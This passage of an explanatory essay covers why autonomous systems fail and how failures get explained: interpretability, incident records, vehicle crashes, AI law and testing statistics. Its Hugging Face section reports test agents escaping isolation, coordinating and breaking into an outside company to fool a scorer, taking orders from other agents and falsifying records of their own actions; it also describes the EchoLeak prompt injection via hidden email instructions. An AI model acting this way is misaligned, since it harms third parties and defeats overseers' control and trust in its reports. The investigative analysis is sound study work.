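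The method is still far from useful in an accident investigation. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The prompts were mostly short, while an agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens. The readable network also only approximates the real one. Using the method requires access to the model itself, which an outside investigator may not get. The researchers who investigated the most serious known failure of language-model agents had to work from text alone.

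### What did the agents at Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later.

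The obvious explanation for the attack was that the agents were trying to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave this as the goal. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she assumed the same before she helped to investigate (Cotra, 2026).

Cotra, her colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the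 agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. (The beliefs and motives here are the ones the agents expressed in text, whether or not anything in the network deserves those names.)

The best argument for this is the order of events. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of the first message on the board, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. One agent confirmed the method by comparing its result with a flag it had captured. This was more than a day before the attack, so the agents already had the answers they were supposedly trying to steal.

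The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by another route, so they didn't use these flags. They attacked another company to get past this check. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags.

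Nobody could have worked this out from the agents' actions. Downloading private datasets from Hugging Face is consistent with searching for answers and with searching for clues about the scorer. Examining how OpenAI had really set up the test would not have helped either, because the agents were mistaken about it. The explanation depends on what the controller took to be true, as it does when a van brakes for a sheet of plastic, and here the only record of that was text the agents had written.

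The investigators also looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
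| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 97 is weak evidence that the agents were more interested in the scorer than in the answers, since 89 of the same 100 also expressed an interest in solutions or earlier attempts. A second classification, by main motive, put about 60% of the agents under understanding the scorer and about 30% under finding solutions or earlier attempts. Even these categories overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could also show how the scorer had treated it. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The claim that most agents were mainly interested in the scorer therefore depends more on the order of events than on the count.

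#### Was the reasoning text candid?

There are fairly good reasons to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. The agents often wrote down things that counted against them. One noted that breaking into an outside company was beyond the scope of its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found no agent that planned to disguise its reasoning. The attack also took hundreds of agents several days, and Emmons and colleagues' evidence suggests that this kind of behaviour is hard to carry out without reasoning about it in text.

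Evidence from outside the reasoning text also gives some support to the account that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. According to Forlini, OpenAI's own report found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. This finding does not depend on interpreting the agents' motives.

Even when an agent writes that it wants to help its peers, the text can't show which part of its training made it inclined to. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. Nobody tested this, because the investigation did not cover causes in training.

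#### What remained uncertain

In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The investigators' account of the motive is less vulnerable to this falsification than their account of the actions, because they inferred the motive mostly from the agents' reasoning.

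Missing material was a bigger problem at first. On the first visit, which OpenAI had planned as the only one, the team started with about 80 transcripts and then received around 200 more. OpenAI later estimated that these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. To check the final set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, so the final set seems nearly complete for the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Cotra told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the team learned about important matters, such as how the agents organised themselves, only on the last day. A report based on the two days originally offered would have missed them.

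The analysis is harder to defend. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues disclose this and list what went wrong. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which Wijk described to The Indian Express as "very credulous".

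This could distort the findings. In one example, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, its review suggested that the first agent had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too alarming.

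The investigators noticed no outright lies in the analysis but doubt they would have detected any. Using a model from another company would have removed the conflict of interest, though probably not the mistakes. Readers are relying on one language model's account of other models' self-reports, spot-checked by three tired people. The reported order of events is fairly reliable, because it appears in messages that the investigators could read directly. Claims about how often something happened, or that a search found nothing, deserve less confidence.

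About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or run the most useful test, which was to repeat the task with one added sentence telling the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. The explanation would be about as well supported as such explanations can be if the agents then submitted their flags and left other companies alone, but wrong or at least incomplete if they still looked for a way into Hugging Face.

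### Who set the terms?

OpenAI chose the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the team, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. They also left out what happened after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

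OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, of the more than 100 in the private version, so the rest are paraphrased or left out. Outsiders can't check whether a paraphrase is fair, which matters when the exact wording is the evidence. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

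Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's boss, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the later break-in at OpenAI is better evidence of how severe the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits on an investigation, since outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets to protect. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report doesn't include the prompt it gave the agents. The investigators only summarise it, saying that the agents were told to use the specified weakness and would fail if they used another approach.

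The investigators argue that the alternative was worse. Companies don't have to let anyone in, and a harsh report might lead the next one to refuse. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They call the exercise an excellent precedent and credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice, answering questions freely and supplying the data that let them check how complete their transcripts were.

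This argument is convincing as a comparison with no outside investigation. Without the three researchers, the public would probably still think that the agents' aim was to steal answers. The argument is a weaker reply to the complaint that OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, chose what to investigate. Nothing suggests that OpenAI steered the team towards a flattering account of the motive, and a plan to deceive the scorer is not much more flattering than theft. But the team could not ask about OpenAI's safeguards or training, the subjects most likely to embarrass the company.

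Shortly before the work began, METR had published a list of what a proper investigation needs. According to The Decoder, the list included complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. The team got the interviews and most of the transcripts. It could run only the model used by a twentieth of the agents, and it had no access to the training data.

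In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its internal models and safety measures. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the terms differ between assessors and leave OpenAI with much of the control. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo Research gets four months inside the company, but OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, when it asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

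## What must be recorded, and who can demand an explanation?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could explain it only because OpenAI had stored the agents' reasoning text and let them read it, on terms that OpenAI largely set. After most accidents, the explanation depends on what engineers decided to store years earlier, without that accident in mind, and on who has a legal right to see those records.

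### What a later explanation needs

Suppose the delivery van hits somebody. Each record in this table answers a question that would otherwise stay open.

| Record | Question that stays open without it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | Did the sensors miss the person, or did the software fail to recognise her? |
| Software version | Which other vans have the same fault, and which program should engineers rerun? |
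| Inferred state | What did the van take the object to be, and where did it expect it to go? |
| Options considered | Did the van reject swerving, or never evaluate it? |
| Chosen action | Did the software fail to command braking, or did the brakes fail to respond? |
| Human interventions | Was a driver or a remote operator overriding the software? |
| Synchronised times | Did the warning come before the driver reacted, or after? |

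Some of these records can replace others. An engineer can often recover what the controller inferred and considered by rerunning the exact software with the same inputs, memory state and any random numbers it used. Uber did something like this after the Tempe crash. But raw sensor data needs a lot of storage, and an outsider needs the company's help with the rerun. If the company has retired the software, as OpenAI did with its prototype, a rerun may be impossible. Storing the inferred state when the controller computes it avoids these problems.

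The need to synchronise recorded times is easy to overlook. In Tempe, the car sounded its alert 0.18 seconds before the operator began to steer. If the clocks used to record these two events had differed by 0.2 seconds, she could have appeared to steer before the alert.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store timestamped sensor and relevant internal data, so investigators could find out what the robot did and why. They considered this essential for holding anyone accountable.

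The comparison with aircraft works better for inputs, actions and times than for a neural policy's reasons, because a recorder can't store reasons that the controller never computed.

Winfield also led the work on IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It has a separate transparency scale for each audience, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, lists the audiences as users, the public and bystanders, certifiers and auditors, incident investigators, and advisers in litigation. For users, level 1 requires little more than good documentation. At level 3, they can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. A robot that answers questions fluently but stores nothing can score well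 for users and badly for investigators.

Buyers and regulators can use the standard to specify how much transparency they want, but it doesn't require manufacturers to reach any particular level.

### Two Ford crashes with incomplete records

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Both were using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. One person died in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February and two died in Philadelphia on 3 March. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

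In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the data was missing. A separate data feed to Ford covered only part of the trip and ended five and a half minutes before the crash.

The module that watches the driver's eyes did work. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for one second in total, and otherwise looked at the infotainment screen. Each glance at the road reset the timer for a distraction warning. The record therefore shows why the car never gave that warning, but there is no comparable record of what the car detected ahead.

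The Ford in the Philadelphia crash recorded more. Its camera system did not detect a threat. The system that combines camera and radar data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to request emergency braking. Investigators think the detection came from radar alone, which manufacturers tend to distrust because bridges and other fixed objects can cause false alarms. This explains fairly well why the Ford didn't brake at that moment.

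The recorded data don't show why the Ford detected the stopped vehicles so late. The module kept only the last two seconds before the crash, in which the car travelled about 65 metres. Investigators therefore could not properly assess whether another car, which had just swerved around the stopped vehicles, had hidden them from the Ford until then. The software also requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but it records only requests, not whether the car carries them out, so nobody knows whether the driver received the warning.

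No federal rule required Ford to record any of this. If a car has an event data recorder, Part 563 of the US vehicle regulations specifies what it must store, such as the car's speed before a crash. In 2024, NHTSA extended the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10, but added nothing about automation. Investigators also needed Ford to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could even have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

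Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after about a month. A standing order from NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if such a system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash, but they can report only the crashes they hear about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla, whose cars usually transmit crash data, reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems can explain such a large gap.

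In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notification and to make new cars with partial automation record, at a minimum, whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and whether any part had a fault. These data would show who or what was driving. They would not necessarily explain a failure to brake, because the minimum list doesn't include what the system detected, although the report names hazard detection as critical information. NHTSA could add it under a clause covering "any other systems deemed necessary", but its history on this issue isn't encouraging. The NTSB first asked for data on automated control in 2017, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule.

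Skores's *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* quotes Ford's statement that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is weak reassurance about the San Antonio crash, because the module most likely to reveal a defect had recorded nothing.

### Records for language-model agents

An agent's inputs can include anything it reads, and its actions can go through dozens of other programs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three groups of records:

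- Activity logs contain every prompt, web page, reasoning text, output and action. They also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools.
- System documentation covers the exact model version, its settings, how the developer trained it and what changed in each update. For serious incidents, investigators should also get access to the model itself so they can run it again.
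- Tool information covers which tools the agent had, how it got access to them, what errors they returned and what state they were in, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after.

Under the proposal, an incident report would contain the model version, a description of the tools and redacted logs. The developer would keep the complete logs in case an investigator asks for them.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the full logs matter. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for its user's request, or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Better marking of untrusted text might prevent the first failure but not the second, so outsiders can't judge without the logs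 whether Microsoft's fix addressed the actual cause.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that regulators and researchers haven't agreed on what incident reports are for. A report meant to support a causal analysis needs far more detail than one that only flags an event for investigation. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automatic monitoring reported 38.3% of incidents. Agents' memory systems may also not let an investigator trace which agent passed on a piece of information.

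### What the law demands

#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on logs, incidents and explanations, but together they don't give people a right to know why a machine hurt someone. Article 12, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system, but they don't have to include the states the system inferred or the options it rejected. Under Article 19, as printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

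Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened, so near misses don't count.

Article 86, titled "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Explorer*, is the only one of these that grants a right to an explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk system to decide whether someone gets a loan, for example, that person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, including road traffic.

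In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 73 and 86 keep the general date of 2 August 2026, but they depend on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so they probably have little effect until the postponed rules apply.

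Most of the Act doesn't apply to cars, which it leaves to vehicle law. The 2026 amendment did the same for machinery, which would include a warehouse robot. However, the Commission must add equivalent duties on logs and incidents to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Providers of the largest general-purpose models must report serious incidents under separate rules. Ezell and colleagues found that the third draft of the EU's code of practice called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which comes close to requiring an explanation, but the EU had not described how to conduct the analysis.

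#### Product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) changes who bears the loss when nobody can explain a failure. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so it covers a robotaxi company that develops its own cars, even if the company sells only rides.

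An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if proportionate, to present it in an easily understandable way. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if, after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical complexity, but shows that they are likely. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, claimants need only argue that they face such difficulties, so a person injured by an AI system should not have to explain how it works. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, which is hard if it doesn't understand its own controller.

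The directive has gaps. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, and the maker of a neural policy may well argue this. Compensation for lost data excludes data used professionally, so Jason Lemkin's business records, which Replit's agent deleted, would not have qualified.

#### Vehicles and frontier models

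Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the EU have needed a recorder that, according to the NTSB, stores the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping also requires a log of when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or started an emergency manoeuvre. The logged times need to be accurate only to within a second, which is enough to establish who was driving but too imprecise to reconstruct a crash as quick as the one in Tempe. The United States does not apply this regulation.

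The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, much as existing bodies do for aircraft and railways. They can obtain evidence and publish their findings. Their job is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition of an incident. In the definition as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not have met that condition. A model deceiving its developer can count as an incident even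 if no one is injured, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

| Rule | Who receives it | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Part 563 | Whoever may lawfully read the recorder | Data, but not about automation |
| NHTSA's standing order | NHTSA | A crash report |
| EU crash recorders and UN Regulation 157 | Mainly authorities | Data |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers, and authorities on request | Data |
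| AI Act, Article 73 | Authorities | A report, followed by an investigation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | An explanation, but only of decisions about people |
| EU product liability directive | The injured person, through a court | Evidence, in understandable form if the court orders it |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Inspectors | Evidence, from which inspectors write an explanation |
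| California's SB 53 | State authorities | An incident report |

Authorities can ask for more in individual cases, as NHTSA did when it asked Waymo to explain the car's decisions in Santa Monica. But none of these rules gives a pedestrian a general right to be told why a car hit them.

### What a court needs

Buiten and colleagues, a lawyer and two computer scientists, start from the facts that must be proved in a claim for damages. Against a manufacturer, these are a defect and its causal link to the harm. The defect might be a failed sensor, or a system not designed or trained well enough for the place where it was operating. Against a user, the claimant generally has to prove a breach of a duty of care, such as the duty to keep watching the road.

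Current methods provide only part of this. Many are tools for experts that show which inputs influenced an output. Methods that look for input changes that would have altered the output seem more promising, but Buiten and colleagues warn that they don't yet satisfactorily distinguish causation from correlation. Rerunning a crash with obstacles removed gives better evidence of causation, but it tests the effect of the obstacles, and the court needs evidence of a defect in the car.

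Courts may also want to know how often the whole fleet fails, and in which situations, which an explanation of a single action can't show. They may also need what the paper calls second-order explanations, which are accounts of what the manufacturer told users about the system beforehand. In the BlueCruise crashes, for example, Ford's owner's manual stated that emergency braking worked up to the car's maximum speed and could detect stationary vehicles, but that darkness might reduce its performance. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. A court deciding how far the drivers could rely on the car would want both statements, and neither is in any recording of the crashes.

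Buiten and colleagues accept that a court can sometimes assign liability without knowing exactly what happened inside the system, by asking whether the company tested the car for such roads and marketed it responsibly. They also think companies shouldn't be able to defend themselves by saying that nobody knows why an AI did something, and should have to explain how they dealt with its unpredictability. This seems right, because a company that sells a controller it can't explain has chosen to take a risk that the people it injures didn't choose.

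### Reasons to withhold information

Privacy is the best argument against recording everything. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes also records the driver's face, and an agent's log may contain passwords, medical questions or a company's email. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymized data, so removing names may not be enough.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period, and longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does risky work, such as making financial decisions. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could have nothing stored. A limited period is a sensible compromise if the company hears about an incident before the logs are deleted. Ford heard about the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when a 30-day log would have been close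 to deletion.

Even the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the product liability directive, an injured person generally has three years from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could therefore lawfully delete the decisive log before the injured person sues. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the company's disposal, so it's unclear whether a court would presume a defect because the company couldn't produce a deleted log. The claimant might instead have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

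Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse disclosure. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it lets courts protect secrets during and after the proceedings. For instance, a judge can restrict who sees a controller's source code. The injured person can then still get evidence without the company's secrets reaching its competitors.

In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, so a company can't use it to withhold its logs. The privilege generally covers what people are forced to say, not recordings that already exist, such as the pedal data from Katy. But an engineer or remote operator who fears prosecution may stay silent, and an investigator may then never learn why that person approved a setting or answered "No".

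Aviation deals with this by separating investigation from blame. US law bars courts from admitting NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, and the UK's inspectors for self-driving vehicles will similarly focus on prevention. The separation encourages people to talk, but it shouldn't protect those who mislead an investigation. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about its San Francisco accident and agreed to pay $500,000.

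Aviation also has a workable rule for sensitive recordings. The NTSB can listen to everything a cockpit voice recorder captured, but it can't publish the audio. Instead, it releases a transcript of the relevant parts. The same rule would suit an agent's logs, which mix evidence with other people's private information. Readers would still have to trust the investigator's selection, as they do with the paraphrased reasoning from the Hugging Face attack, but the company under investigation would no longer decide what they can read.

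## Is explanation necessary for safety, or are testing and records enough?

The law mostly leaves people to work out why a controller acted. Some researchers think a machine that can't explain its actions shouldn't be running at all, while others would rather put the effort into testing. Much of this dispute developed around medicine and criminal justice, where a program usually advises a doctor or judge, who then decides. In a driverless car, no person makes the final decision, so some of the arguments apply less well.

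### Correct it or disable it

In her 2018 talk *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin takes the most demanding position, that autonomous machines must be able to explain themselves to be safe. Their explanations should justify their actions in a coherent story, be open to challenge in legal proceedings, and let people audit the machines. If an explanation is inadequate or inappropriate, someone should correct the machine or disable it.

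Gilpin also proposes monitors inside the car that check whether the output of each part is reasonable. One prototype received the description "a mailbox crossing the street", looked up mailboxes in a database of everyday facts, and rejected the description because mailboxes don't move on their own. Another version accepted the description when it also mentioned a hurricane. Such a monitor could catch some perception errors before the car acts on them and would leave a readable reason for distrusting the camera.

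The talk also includes a failure, in which the monitor rejected "a penguin eats food" because it took food for an animal that lives in the refrigerator. Under a strict version of Gilpin's rule, an operator might have to disable a machine that had observed the penguin correctly. A false but coherent explanation is more dangerous, because it would pass. Language-model agents can produce such explanations regardless of what they did, and a rule that penalizes poor explanations gives developers a reason to train for ones that sound good.

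The rule is easier to defend if the explanation can come from investigators and "adequate" means that somebody has tested the explanation. Uber's car in Tempe produced no explanation of its own, but engineers could explain the crash from its recorded data, and it was sensible to keep the fleet off public roads until they had. The rule then sets a condition for returning to service after a serious failure, without requiring an explanation for every action of every machine.

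### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that after-the-fact explanations are the wrong goal. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, people could use it instead, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

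Even if a simple model closely matches another model's outputs, the two may work differently. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race. If so, ProPublica's model could match many of the scores without describing how COMPAS produced them.

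She would replace such programs with models that people can read in full. An algorithm found this one in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It was about as accurate there as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

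Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Her proposed rule is milder than her paper's title. It would bar anyone from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform.

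A controller that drives from camera images may have no readable alternative that performs equally well, and the rule then permits the black box. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from data with meaningful columns such as age. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into it. Similarly, an exact decision-tree controller can be far too large to read, and a small one may perform worse.

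Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations that imitate a whole model. "The van braked because a person stepped out, and would otherwise have driven on" is a claim about one action, not an imitation of the van's controller, and it can be completely true. An engineer can test it by rerunning the controller with the person removed from its input. Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger against surrogate policies than against explanations in general.

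### Reliability first

Others argue that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. Buijsman (2026) presents and then criticises their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma think a doctor may trust a dose recommended by a medical AI system because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculation. They do not count a system as reliable just because it scores well on test data. For example, they would reject a program that rated people's criminality from their faces, even if it scored well, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality.

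Alex John London argues that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain harms the patients whose diseases that system misses. The history of medicine partly supports this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A plausible theory about how breast cancer spreads led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary, until trials showed that smaller operations were as effective.

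Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes across groups, without explaining the model. For a car's controller, the equivalent would be comparing how often the car fails to stop for adults and for children.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also opposes a general requirement for explainable AI, but for a different reason. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Refusing someone a loan requires an explanation, while many harmless decisions don't. The catch is that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable. He argues that anyone who knows this could program the rule directly and wouldn't need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not be used for decisions that require explanations.

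That argument doesn't work well for driving. An engineer can recognise a lorry's shadow as a bad reason to brake without being able to write a rule that finds people in camera images. Robbins himself grants that if a self-driving car swerved into a barrier and killed its passengers, an explanation would help to prevent a repeat. He objects that this doesn't account for everything people want from a principle of explainability.

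A more serious problem with relying on tests is that the test data can have the same flaw as the training data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in those records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home on that basis could have killed some of them. The researchers knew about the pattern because they could read it in a rule-based model.

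Someone who puts reliability first can correctly answer that this was the wrong test, and that a proper trial would have measured what happened to patients when doctors followed the model. But such a trial would have put the asthma patients at risk to find out what was already clear from reading the rule.

### Three million trials

Testing also has a statistical limit, which matters most for rare failures. After *n* independent failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3/*n*, which is why 50,000 runs without a failure along the Tempe route proved so little. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials if none fail, about 4.7 million if one fails, and about 6.3 million if two fail.

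A good controller can easily miss this target. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, its chance of completing three million trials without a failure is e^(−1.5), or 22%. Even a controller ten times as safe as required would have only a 74% chance.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to road deaths. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The argument is weaker now that fleets have grown. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars drove 150 miles a day, they would cover the distance in about 20 months.

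But the company would probably update the software many times in those 20 months, and strictly speaking, each update resets the count to zero. Engineers can count the earlier miles only if they assume that the update made nothing worse, and that assumption needs its own evidence. New conditions have the same effect, since miles driven in dry cities are weak evidence of safety in snow.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a company replays 1,000 recorded scenes 3,000 times each, and the controller always responds to a scene in the same way. The three million runs then count as only 1,000 trials, so the bound is 3 in 1,000. Language-model agents are even harder to test. Users keep giving them new tasks and attackers look for inputs that will make them fail, so no sample of past tasks represents their future inputs well.

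Engineers need much less testing if an explanation identifies a problem that occurs more often than crashes, such as the changing labels in Tempe. To show that a repair had reduced that problem to less than one in 1,000 trips, they would need about 3,000 trips without it, which a large fleet could complete in an afternoon. But the repair would remove only one way of hitting someone, and other faults would still need their own tests.

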